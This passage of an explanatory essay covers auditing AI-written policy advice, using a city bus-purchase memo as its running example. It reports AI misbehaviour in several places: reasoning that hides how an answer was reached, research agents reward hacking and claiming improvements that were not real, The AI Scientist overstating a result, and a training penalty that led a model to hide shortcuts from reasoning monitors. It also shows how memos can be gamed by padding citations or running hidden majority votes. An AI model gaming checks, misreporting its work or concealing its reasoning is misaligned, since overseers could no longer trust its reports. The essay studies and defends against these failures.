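Within a calculation, the steps a model writes can also differ from the steps it actually took. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote an intermediate value of 0.8 as if it had calculated it, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the 4. In other cases, a model writes a wrong step but still gives the right answer because it corrected the mistake internally. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that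 models can also keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, too late to affect it.

Future models may also show less of their reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

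An unfaithful explanation is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithfulness across several models and datasets and found no consistent connection between unfaithfulness and whether answers were correct. However, models tended to be less certain of answers that depended on steps outside the expected line of reasoning.

### Finding a cause by changing the prompt

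The most direct way to find out what caused an answer is to change something and ask again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that does this automatically for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, because it adds 2 to a random number from 0 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, usually as 2 to 9. When the system renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had been causing it.

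An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2 and takes 5 to 15 experiments. Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity and asked it to predict which changes to a prompt would affect the answer. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than by reading the conversation alone. The city can delete the official's praise and run the prompt 30 more times without such tools.

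### How Open-Endedness Bench reads a record

The execution record is better suited to a different question, which is whether the work supports what the system wrote. Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, tested this on AI agents that do research. They used 119 existing runs on 12 tasks, in which agents trained small language models, designed chips or tried to beat a record for training speed. Their method uses no reference answers and no final scores. It has five steps:

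1. Code converts the log into a standard format. Each step has an action, the result that came back and the agent's notes. A separate file lists the task's rules.
2. A judge model reads five steps at a time and copies out excerpts that contain an action, a belief, a prediction or a question. Code then searches for each excerpt in the record and discards any that doesn't match exactly.
3. The judge model answers closed questions about the excerpts, such as whether a certain test bears on a certain prediction. It answers each question three times, and the majority decides.
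4. Code links the agent's statements to the actions that tested them. Every statement starts as untested, and becomes supported or contradicted when a test returns a result.
5. Code calculates the scores.

Only the result of an executed action can support a statement. If an agent writes "this design is faster" but never runs the design, the statement remains untested, no matter how convincingly the agent argues for it.

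Most of the scores use one formula:

score = (opportunities taken) / (opportunities offered)

An opportunity is a situation that calls for a certain response. Each experiment, for example, gives the agent an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. In one run the agent made 59 checks, 33 of which changed the status of something it had written. It also launched 62 experiments and properly judged the results of 30. Its score for experiments is the average of the two shares:

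(33/59 + 30/62) / 2 ≈ 0.52

The evidence contradicted three of the same agent's ideas, and the agent either repaired each idea or explained why it failed. It gets no score for this because the method requires at least five such cases, which prevents a perfect score based on only three.

Evidence, experiments, revision and reward hacking each get a separate score. Reward hacking means manipulating the evaluation instead of doing the task well. The reward hacking score is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of instances, so a run with none scores 1 and a run with one scores 0.5.

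The exact-match rule stops the judge model from inventing quotations, but not from misunderstanding real ones. Two scores for the same record typically differed by 0.04 when the same judge model gave both, and by 0.08 when different models did. This consistency shows that the scores have good reliability, but not that they measure sound research.

Incomplete notes can also distort the results. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.78 for evidence but only 0.08 for experiments. Shi and colleagues explain that a model scores low for experiments if its record omits its reasoning, because the method can't tell whether the reasoning was left out of the record or never happened. A low score may therefore come from good work that was poorly recorded.

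### Claimed and real improvements

After an experiment, an agent often writes that the result was an improvement. Two of the benchmarks had logged each experiment's actual result, so Shi and colleagues could check 310 experiments on training speed and 150 on chip design. An improvement counted as real if it beat the best result so far in the same run.

| What the agent wrote about the result | Really an improvement, training speed | Really an improvement, chip design |
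|---|---|---|
| It was an improvement | 16% | 29% |
| It was not an improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% |

Only 16% to 29% of agents' claimed improvements were real. On training speed, the claims were still somewhat informative, because a claimed improvement was far more likely to be real than a result the agent had dismissed. On chip design, they were almost uninformative, because claimed improvements were real 29% of the time and results on which the agent gave no verdict were real 31% of the time.

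For training speed, the main cause was noise. Running the same program twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so a lucky run looked like progress. Of the agents' 324 follow-up experiments on claimed improvements, 194 (60%) built on one that wasn't real.

This comparison needed the logged results, which are a kind of answer key. The record of the bus memo contains no such results for the total cost of a fleet over twelve years. The staff could still check the record for the same habit, such as basing a conclusion on a single run of a forecasting model when a second run would have given a different figure.

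### Thirteen flags without a finding

For 90 of the 91 runs that trained language models, auditors had already ruled on whether the agent cheated. They found cheating in 11, and Open-Endedness Bench flagged 10 of those. The record of the other run left out the script that created the training data, so a check that reads only the record could not detect the cheating.

The benchmark also flagged runs in which the auditors had found nothing. These are the counts by task, where each task was to train a model for a different test:

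| Test | Runs | Flagged by the benchmark | Cheating found by auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| HumanEval | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| HealthBench | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| GPQA | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Arena-Hard | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| AIME | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 91 | 23 | 11 |

The benchmark flagged 23 runs, including 10 of the 11 with an auditor's finding. One HumanEval run had no ruling and may be among the other 13, so the auditors cleared either 12 or 13 of those. If all the cleared runs it flagged were false alarms, fewer than half of the benchmark's flags would be right, and it would have wrongly flagged about 15% of the 79 runs that the auditors cleared.

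They aren't necessarily false alarms, because the auditors ruled only on whether an agent had put test items into the training data or used a forbidden model. The benchmark also counts repeating the same training with different random numbers and keeping the best result, and reporting a score on part of the test as if it were the score on all of it. Three of the four instances it found in runs by GPT models involved repeated training. An auditor checking only for the first two offences would correctly have found neither in those runs.

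But the evidence for most of the 13 is weak. On every task except BFCL, the number of instances equals the number of flagged runs, so each flagged run had exactly one instance. At least 10 of the 13 therefore depend on a single verdict by the judge model, whereas the runs with confirmed cheating had a median of three instances. Some of these flags might disappear on a second scoring, because the reward-hacking score changed by 0.09 on average between two scorings of the same record, and a single instance lowers a clean run's score from 1 to 0.5. Someone would have to read the rule and the excerpt that the judge quoted in each case to determine whether the flags are correct. Until then, 10 out of 11 is a fair estimate of how often the benchmark catches the two offences, and its false-alarm rate is unknown.

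### A proposed standard for auditable research

Open-Endedness Bench works backwards from whatever log exists. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for AI systems to produce a better record in the first place. Their Auditable Autonomous Research standard calls a system auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims without redoing the work, and with much less effort than it took to produce them.

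One example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy rose, but the new method took 23% more computation and 18% more time. The system's paper still presented the result as improved training efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but independent evaluators spent hours working out how the system had reached its conclusion.

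Under the standard, a system would save a graph that connects each source to the reasoning steps that used it, and those steps to the claims in the final text. Each connection has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts". The standard defines four measures, and the last column shows their values for an invented example with four sources and three claims.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
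| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to their sources / all claims | 1/3 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim / all citations | 1/4 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the system reports / all conflicts between sources | 0/2 |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | not given |

A system decides whether a source supports a claim by comparing a score from 0 to 1 with a threshold, so soundness depends on where someone sets the threshold. The example also shows how easily people can disagree about what to count. The 1/4 is one valid citation out of four in the paper's diagram, but one traceable claim out of four in the text, although there are only three claims.

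In the same example, a system with a full graph scores 1 on the first three measures. But Rasheed and colleagues constructed that example to illustrate the idea, so it isn't evidence that a real system would do as well. Contradiction transparency is also hard to measure because its denominator includes conflicts that nobody may have noticed. For the bus memo, the staff would have to compare all the sources with each other to count the conflicts.

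Rasheed and colleagues argue that ordinary logs are insufficient because they show what a system did but not why. A graph would help a reader follow the argument from a road test to the recommendation. However, a language model would write the reasoning steps in the graph, and could do so after settling on the conclusion. The graph would then organize the system's account of its work, but the same doubts would remain about whether that account reflects the real cause of the recommendation.

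### Mismatched claims and missing records

An auditor who can't verify a claim shouldn't conclude that it is false. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, sort the claims of AI research systems into supported, drifted and unverifiable. A claim has drifted if the record shows a mismatch, for example when a system tests one method and reports the result for another. It is unverifiable if the record is too incomplete to decide. They define

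audit claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) / all claims

XCIENTIST's developers compared it with three other systems on three research tasks, checking the connections from sources to ideas, from ideas to code, and from experiments to conclusions. XCIENTIST's rates were between 3.6% and 16.7%, and the other systems' were between 10.0% and 100%.

The measure's name makes the three other systems look worse than they were. One had a rate of 100% on a task because all 16 of its claims about code were unverifiable, though none had a confirmed mismatch. Overall, the three systems had 14 confirmed mismatches and 172 unverifiable results out of 344 comparisons, while XCIENTIST had 3 confirmed mismatches and 26 unverifiable results out of 362. So most of XCIENTIST's advantage came from keeping better records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and report the two counts separately. The staff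 should also report them separately for the bus memo.

### Goodhart's law

All of these checks become less informative once someone is trying to pass them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a check passes 95% of correct recommendations and 70% of incorrect ones. A pass then raises a council member's confidence from 60% to 67%. If a developer adjusts the system until 95% of its incorrect recommendations pass too, a pass leaves the confidence at 60%. This can happen without the developer intending it, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, and it's often easier to change how a memo looks than to improve the advice.

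Padding a memo with citations is the simplest way to game a check. Suppose four of a memo's six citations support their sentences, so its citation precision is 67%. The system then adds 14 obvious statements, such as "Diesel engines burn fuel", each with a citation that supports it. Precision rises to 18/20, or 90%, but the two bad citations remain. If one of them is for the battery price forecast that the recommendation relies on, the recommendation is as weak as before.

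A system can also write its memo to satisfy a known checklist. If the frozen list for a question includes "admits that winter range is uncertain", the memo earns the credit with one sentence, even if its cost calculation still uses the summer range. Closed questions help judges agree, but they also make it clear to developers what the memo has to contain.

Reproducibility is easy to fake as well. Suppose a system recommends electric buses in 60% of its runs and diesel in 40%. Two runs will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The developer then changes the system so that it secretly runs 101 times for each memo and reports the majority answer. That answer will be electric buses about 98% of the time, so two memos will agree in about 96% of cases. The evidence about buses hasn't changed, but the council no longer learns that the choice was close.

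People can also manipulate the sources that AI systems use. A bus manufacturer that wants AI systems to cite it could publish a page with short, quotable sentences about prices and range, and have its dealers repeat them on their own websites. A system that copied a false range from the page would pass a source support check, and a count of sources would make the figure look well established. Fabricated material already reaches the indexes that AI systems search. Rasheed and colleagues point to AI-written fake papers in Google Scholar, and to an investigation at the publisher Hindawi that had led to more than 11,300 retractions by 2024. These cases show how false evidence enters the indexes, but they don't show how often AI systems cite it or how much of it people wrote for that purpose. The staff can compare the manufacturer's range with measurements from a city that already runs the buses.

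### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

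If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, the number of unmentioned ones grew about fourfold:

1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

The number the model did mention fell by only about 10%. The problem had grown by a quarter, but anyone who tracked only the words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google describes the first run as small and not part of any product, and the second was probably small too, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. Google gives the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

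Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, and adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the test for it didn't exist yet. A model with that ability could produce whatever reasoning a check rewards.

Ordinary training may also make reasoning less open, even if nobody penalizes the reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues tested four versions of the open model OLMo-3, saved at successive stages of training. The version trained on examples of good answers followed hints most often but was also the most open about it. It would often work out the right answer, notice that the hint conflicted with it, and then choose the hinted answer. The next version, trained further on preferences between answers, followed hints less often. But when it did,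 it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present the answer as its own. The study tested one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

### Defences and their limits

The staff can keep some of their checks secret. If a developer doesn't know which citations the staff will open, padding a memo with easy ones is less useful. Suppose a memo has 100 citations and 20 of them don't support their sentences. If the staff open 10 at random, they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one bad one. But if only one citation is bad and the whole recommendation depends on it, they have just a 10% chance of finding it. They should always open the sources for figures that could change the advice, and check a random sample of the rest.

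Secret checks also become less useful with repeated use. A developer who submits 50 versions of a system and sees the score each time can keep whichever version does best, and will gradually fit the system to a checklist they have never seen. The staff can slow this by reporting only an overall pass or fail and by changing the list.

An agent gains less from empty writing when only executed actions earn credit. Shi and colleagues list five ways an agent could try to exploit their scores and give a defence against each.

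| Attempt | Defence |
|---|---|
| State many trivial hypotheses | A statement earns nothing until an action tests it. |
| Present information from a tool as a new insight | The record shows where the information first appeared. |
| Cite its own earlier thoughts as evidence | Only links to executed actions count. |
| Admit a mistake without changing anything | The work itself has to change afterwards. |
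| Avoid predictions that could turn out wrong | Every experiment counts in the denominator, with or without a prediction. |

Nobody has yet tested these defences on agents that knew about the scoring or were trained against it. An agent could still run easy experiments with predictable results, since those are real actions. The method also relies on software outside the agent's control to write the record, because an agent that could edit its own log could add a prediction after seeing the result. The method is also slow, with a median of 652 calls to the judge model per run.

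The rule also works better for some parts of a recommendation than for others. The staff can require the system to run the cost calculation at three diesel prices and save the output. Reading is harder to verify, because the staff can tell from a log that the system opened a report but not that it took account of the contents. No action could support how the system weighs cleaner air against lower fares, so a score of this kind does not check that part of the memo.

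After the developer has finished the system, the staff can also write new questions, reverse the order of the options and run the prompt several times themselves. They should ask for the individual runs as well as the final memo, because the runs would show if a recommendation presented as unanimous came from a 60–40 split. If the developer trains the next version on the new questions, the staff will have to write others, because the old ones will no longer be a fresh test.

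## From passed checks to a correct recommendation

A recommendation can be correct in two senses. It can be the option that the evidence supports best, or it can be the option that turns out best in fact. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that electric buses would save the city $20 million over their lifetime, and a 30% chance that they would cost it $30 million more than diesel. The expected saving is

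0.70 × 20 − 0.30 × 30 = $5 million

so for a city that cares only about the average cost, buying them is the better-supported choice. It will still be the wrong choice in fact 30% of the time. No check on the memo could lower that figure, because the evidence that would tell the two cases apart doesn't exist yet.

"Best supported" also depends on which evidence counts. An option can be best supported by the four reports a system read but not by all forty that exist.

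### When a procedure can guarantee the result

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways in which a procedure can lead to a just result:

- *Perfect procedural justice*: there is an independent standard for the right result, and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If two people want equal shares of a cake, one can cut it and let the other choose first.
- *Imperfect procedural justice*: there is an independent standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A court should convict only the guilty, but even a properly run trial can convict an innocent person.
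- *Pure procedural justice*: there is no independent standard. A fair lottery makes the result fair, whoever wins, provided that the organizers really followed the rules.

The arithmetic in the bus memo is close to the cake example, because anyone who reruns the sum with the same inputs will find a mistake if there is one. Facts and forecasts are more like the trial example. The question of what a bus costs to run in 2035 will have a true answer, but careful researchers can still get it wrong.

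The weighting of cleaner air against lower fares comes closest to the lottery. If the council debates the weighting and votes on it under fair rules, the result has authority because of how the members reached it. But the vote has to take place, because an AI system that predicts the council's vote doesn't give the council a say. Some people would also deny that a fair vote is enough. They would call the weighting wrong if it ignored the asthma of children who live beside the depot, however the members had voted.

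### The argument from process to correctness

Someone who wants to infer from a memo's process that its advice is correct needs an argument like this:

1. The factual claims are true.
2. The evidence is representative of everything that bears on the choice.
3. The inferences from the evidence hold.
4. The forecasts are sound.
5. The weights are those of the people who asked for the advice.
6. Therefore the recommended option is the best.

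The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. A sound forecast is a probability, so the premises can establish only that the option is the best supported. The argument also assumes that the memo compared every serious option. If it compared only buying 200 electric buses and keeping the diesel fleet, buying 40 might be better than either.

| Premise | Check | What a pass shows | What stays untested |
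|---|---|---|---|
| The claims are true | Source support | The cited pages contain the claims | Whether the pages are right |
| The evidence is representative | Source coverage | The system used most of the sources on a list | Sources missing from the list, and results that nobody published |
| The inferences hold | Rerunning the calculations, consistency checks | The sums are right and the answers don't contradict each other | Whether this was the right calculation to do |
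| The forecasts are sound | Consistency of the probabilities, scores on past forecasts | The probabilities fit together, and similar forecasts did well | Whether the future will resemble the past |
| The weights are the city's | Comparing the memo's weights with the council's decision | The memo uses the weights that the council chose | Whether the council would choose them again after more thought |
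| The memo compared every serious option | Asking supporters and opponents to list options in advance | The memo covers the listed options | Options that nobody thought of |

Agreement between several AI systems could support any of the first four premises, but only weakly if the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

Small doubts about the premises add up. If each of the five numbered premises has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. If they aren't independent, the chance can be anywhere from 50%, if no two premises can be false together, to 90%, if all five are always true or false together.

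Advice based on a false premise can still be right. Suppose that, when at least one premise is false, the memo picks the better-supported of its two options half the time. Then

P(best supported) = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.5 ≈ 80%

The "half" is a guess, and it may be too low, because many errors are too small to affect the choice. If a bus costs $950,000 instead of $940,000, the same option will probably win. Staff can find out which premises matter by changing the doubtful ones one at a time and recalculating the recommendation.

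### Good care and death rates in hospitals

Hospitals have long measured both process and outcomes, so researchers can compare how well hospitals follow good practice with their risk-adjusted mortality, the death rate after allowing for how ill the patients were. Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007), in *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, reviewed 36 studies that measured both and contained 51 comparisons between them. Better care was associated with lower mortality in 26 comparisons and higher mortality in nine, and the other 16 showed no correlation. Three of the 26 depended on a single unusual hospital.

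Pitches and colleagues concluded that the idea that hospitals with higher mortality give worse care is "neither consistent nor reliable". Studies still found the expected result nearly three times as often as its opposite, which suggests a weak link rather than none. This count may overstate the link, because some studies used the same hospital data and because researchers may be less likely to publish a paradoxical result.

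*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) also found a weak link between measures of care and patient survival. Bradley and colleagues compared 962 American hospitals on publicly reported measures of heart attack care, such as whether patients got aspirin and how quickly doctors restored blood flow to the heart. Some of the measures correlated with 30-day death rates, but all of them together explained only 6.0% of the variation in those rates between hospitals.

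*Hospital quality measures* (Ngantcha, Le-Pogam and colleagues, 2017) compared five process indicators in French hospitals with mortality at 30, 60 and 90 days after admission. The indicators for prescriptions after a heart attack, team meetings about cancer patients and the completeness of medical records showed no significant association with mortality. Hospitals with better anaesthetic records had lower mortality at 30 days but not later. This result was barely significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests, so it could be due to chance.

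The clearest association was with an indicator for weighing patients within two days of admission. The model's estimate of mortality at 60 days was 49% lower for a hospital that recorded everyone's weight than for one that recorded nobody's. Weighing can help doctors notice malnutrition, but it is unlikely to halve the death rate. Hospitals that weigh everyone are probably careful in other ways too. If so, a hospital that started weighing patients only to raise its score might save very few lives. Accurate citations could likewise be a sign of a careful AI system without being the reason its advice is good.

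### How noise can hide a real benefit

Outcomes are so noisy that a weak correlation doesn't show that good care makes little difference. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of dying after a heart attack from 10% to 8%. One hospital gives it to 90% of its patients and another gives it to all of them, so their expected death rates are 8.2% and 8.0%. If each hospital treats 200 patients, chance alone gives each death rate a standard deviation of about

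√(0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

This is nearly ten times the difference the drug makes. A study of such hospitals would find almost no correlation between prescribing and survival, even though the drug prevents two deaths for every 100 patients who take it.

Pitches and colleagues cite a simulation in which bad care caused some of the deaths. A tenth of the hospitals were bad, meaning that better care could have prevented 25% of their deaths, compared with 5% in the others. Selecting hospitals with high death rates found only 35% of the bad ones, and 48% of the hospitals selected were not bad.

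Small studies make the problem worse. *Variation in clinical outcomes and process of care measures* (Lawrence, Lim and McKeever, 2020) reviewed 22 studies of pneumonia. Care varied consistently between hospitals, but only five of the 11 studies that tested for differences in hospital deaths found any. The other six each compared five or fewer hospitals or regions. Only one of the 22 studies allowed for the natural variation between hospitals.

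Studies can also compare patients instead of hospitals. *Performance of hospitals according to the ESC ACCA quality indicators* used British data on heart attacks and found that higher scores on eleven quality indicators went with fewer deaths within 30 days. For patients with high scores on a combined indicator, the odds of dying were about one twenty-fifth of the odds for patients who scored zero. Treatment probably doesn't explain all of this gap. A patient who dies within hours of arriving has little time to receive the recommended care, so early death can also cause a low score.

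The hospital studies therefore don't establish how much good process improves outcomes, but they show that a hospital's process scores predict its death rate poorly. There is no comparable body of evidence on whether AI memos with better citations lead to better decisions.

### Guidelines made by good methods

A clinical guideline is more like the bus memo than hospital care is, because it is a document that recommends some options over others and cites evidence for them. AGREE II, the most common tool for judging guidelines, has 23 items in six groups called domains. *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* (Hoffmann-Eßer, Siering and colleagues, 2017) lists all 23 items.

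| Domain | Items | What one of the items asks |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | Is the health question specific? |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | Did the developers seek patients' views? |
| Rigour of development | 8 | Did they search for evidence systematically? |
| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Are the main recommendations easy to find? |
| Applicability | 4 | Did they consider what the advice would cost to apply? |
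| Editorial independence | 2 | Did they record and address competing interests? |

Appraisers give each item from 1 to 7 points. A domain's score is the share of the available points that it earned:

domain score = (points given − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The items cover how the developers worked and how clearly they reported it. No item covers whether the recommended treatment is the best one, so a guideline could get full marks and still give bad advice.

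In *Rigorous Development does not Ensure that Guidelines are Acceptable*, Nuckols, Lim and colleagues tested whether experts agree with guidelines that score well. They used the original version of AGREE to score five guidelines for treating back, shoulder and wrist problems, and all five got between 81% and 88% for rigour. A panel of 11 surgeons, chiropractors and other specialists then rated the advice on up to 16 topics per guideline. The panel counted advice as valid if it fitted their reading of the evidence or, where the evidence was weak, their own opinion.

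The panel rated between 6% and 50% of each guideline's topics as valid. The guideline with the lowest share, 6%, had scored 83% for rigour, slightly higher than another guideline that had 40% of its topics rated valid.

The panel rated most of the remaining topics as uncertain rather than invalid. Its opinions could be wrong, and it may have been biased against guidelines meant to limit treatment. Since all five guidelines had similar scores for rigour, Nuckols and colleagues couldn't test whether more rigorous guidelines give better advice.

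Leung, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Can you trust clinical practice guidelines for laparoscopic surgery*, looked for such a difference in 63 guidelines on keyhole surgery. They read the evidence the guidelines cited for 1,905 statements and judged whether it justified a strong or a weak recommendation. In the median guideline, their grade differed from the developers' for a third of the statements. The developers tended to make strong recommendations on weak evidence.

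These mismatches were less common in more rigorous guidelines. The published odds ratio implies that the odds of a mismatch were about 25% lower (95% interval 7% to 37%) for every ten percentage points added to a guideline's rigour score. The true effect may be smaller, because Leung and colleagues both scored the rigour and regraded the statements, and their opinion of a guideline could have influenced both.

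The study provides some evidence that a good process produces advice that better fits the evidence it cites. It didn't follow any patients, so it provides no evidence about whether the advice was correct. It also didn't look for studies that the developers had left out, so a guideline that ignored all the contrary evidence could have matched its cited evidence perfectly.

### Research agents with good process scores

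*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark by the MiroMind Team, looks for a similar link in AI research agents. It has 100 tasks, 17 of which ask for a decision or recommendation. Thirteen agents wrote reports, and judge models gave each agent three scores:

- *Process* covers how widely and deeply the agent searched, whether it refined its conclusions, and whether the report matches the recorded work.
- *Synthesis* covers the quality of the report, including its coverage, insight and clarity.
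- *Factuality* is the share of the report's claims that a judge model confirmed, using the web and any files that came with the task.

In *MiroEval*, the process scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of the other two scores. The paper describes process quality as a reliable predictor of overall outcome, but "outcome" means the report's quality, not what happens after someone acts on it.

Neither the process score nor the synthesis score involves a comparison with the truth. The factuality score comes closer, because the judge model looks for evidence beyond the report's own citations. But it applies to individual claims, and nobody tested whether the agents recommended the best options.

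The correlation also compares whole systems. A more capable model tends to search and write better, so both scores can rise together even if searching more carefully would not improve a particular report. The scores also overlap, since the process score partly depends on the report. Three of the top-ranked agents are the MiroMind Team's own. Without them, the published scores for the text-only tasks give a correlation of about 0.77.

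Even the best agent scored only 63 out of 100 on text-only tasks for whether its report's conclusions could be traced back to its recorded work, though it scored 87 for including its main findings in the report. A staff member who reads the bus memo's record may likewise find nothing in it about some of the memo's conclusions.

### Comparison with an existing adviser

If the city can't establish that the memo's advice is correct, it can still ask whether the AI system is a worse adviser than the consultants it already uses. MARIA, the framework by Chen and colleagues, is designed for this weaker claim, which needs no answer key. It defines the marginal risk of switching as

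MR = R(new) − R(baseline)

where each R is a list of measures, such as reliability, fairness, security and cost. One adviser dominates the other only if it is no worse on any of the chosen measures and better on at least one. If the AI system's citations are more accurate than the consultants' but it finds fewer of the relevant reports, neither dominates, and the city needs more tests or further assumptions to choose between them.

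The comparison assumes that the consultants' level of risk is acceptable, which the city may never have tested. It can also mislead if the AI system learned from the consultants' old memos, because the two would then agree for that reason alone. Many of the measures, such as consistency, are also process checks, so they have the same limits.

Chen and colleagues tried the first two of the framework's four phases at an organization that was considering replacing one of its two human reviewers with an AI system. The AI gave stable scores when it reviewed each application ten times, but it generally agreed with the human reviewers less than they agreed with each other. Since nobody knew the right scores, the lower agreement doesn't show which reviewer was better.

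### Gates and averages

As with the checklists for biomedical questions, an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose an appraiser gives a guideline 7 points for seven of the eight items on rigour in AGREE II, but only 1 point for the other, an explicit link between the recommendations and the evidence. The guideline still scores

(50 − 8) / (56 − 8) = 87.5%

The instructions for AGREE II tell appraisers to judge overall quality separately instead of calculating it from the domain scores. Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues found 70 publications that reported overall quality, and in 10 of them the appraisers had apparently averaged the domain scores. But separate judgments are less objective than calculated scores. For 17 of 797 guidelines, the appraisers gave all three possible answers on whether to use it: yes, yes with modifications, and no.

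Staff can avoid both problems by making the essential checks into gates. They decide in advance which checks are essential and what counts as passing. Each gate gives a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail, and staff multiply the results:

overall result = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ

A single 0 makes the product 0, so high marks elsewhere can't make up for it.

Too many gates would stop sound memos. If each of five gates wrongly fails 5% of sound memos, and these errors are independent, only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of sound memos will pass all five. The city should use gates only for faults that could change the advice or mislead the council, and treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

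### A complete audit of the bus memo

Suppose the staff set their rules before the system writes the memo, then save the memo, its sources and the execution record. The results here are invented. The memo must pass each of the first five checks to go further.

| Check | Rule | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the cost calculation | The sources support all of them | 11 of 12. The page cited for future battery prices describes only a past fall. | 92% |
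| Main considerations | The memo answers the objection that an opponent named in advance | 9 of 10 considerations. The missing one is the opponent's objection that the depot can charge only 40 buses until 2031. | 90% |
| Arithmetic | Staff get the same total | They do. | 100% |
| Account of the work | The record confirms every step that the memo reports | 6 of 8 steps. The system opened four cost studies, not twelve, and tried one diesel price, not three. | 75% |
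| Weights | The council chose them | The system chose to value cleaner air at $1.5 million a year. | none |
| Other citations | At least 90% of a random sample support their sentences | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Required reports | The memo uses at least 8 of the 10 on the engineers' list | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Repeated runs | At least 16 of 20 give the same recommendation, in either order of the options | 17 of 20, and 16 of 20 with diesel listed first | 85% |

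The seven shares average 89%, which looks like a good grade. But the memo passes only one of its five gates, the arithmetic.

A failed gate doesn't prove that the advice is wrong, so the staff change one assumption at a time and recalculate. According to the memo, electric buses would leave the city $24 million better off over twelve years, and $18 million of that is the value of cleaner air.

| Change to the memo's calculation | Electric buses compared with diesel |
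|---|---|
| None | $24 million better |
| Battery prices do not fall | $15 million better |
| Cleaner air has no value | $6 million better |
| 160 of the buses stand idle until 2031 | $26 million worse |

Electric buses are still the better choice if battery prices don't fall as forecast, or if the council gives cleaner air no weight. If both happen, electric buses would be $3 million worse than diesel. So if battery prices stay high, the council's choice of weights could determine which buses to recommend.

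The limit at the depot reverses the advice by itself. The 17 runs that recommended electric buses are little reason to doubt this, because they may all have overlooked the same limit. The staff could justify this verdict:

> The memo does not support buying 200 electric buses now. It assumes that all of them can run from the first year, but the depot can charge only 40 until 2031. If this is corrected and the memo's other assumptions are kept, keeping diesel is $26 million better over twelve years. The memo's forecast of battery prices has no source, and its account of the research is partly false. Staff found the other 11 figures in the cited sources but did not test whether those sources are right. The council has not decided how much cleaner air is worth. The memo leaves out the option of buying 40 buses, which the depot could charge.

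The verdict rejects the memo's case for 200 electric buses without recommending that the city keep its whole diesel fleet, because a smaller purchase might be better than both. The council can choose a value for cleaner air and ask the system for a new memo that includes that option. If the new memo recommends 40 buses and passes every gate, the strongest verdict the staff could give is:

> Of the options compared, buying 40 electric buses is best supported by the evidence the system found, given the council's weights. The audit found no fault that would change this advice, but it did not establish that the purchase will turn out best.

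As in the earlier example with Bayes' theorem, that verdict should raise the council's confidence more if wrong recommendations rarely pass the same five gates.
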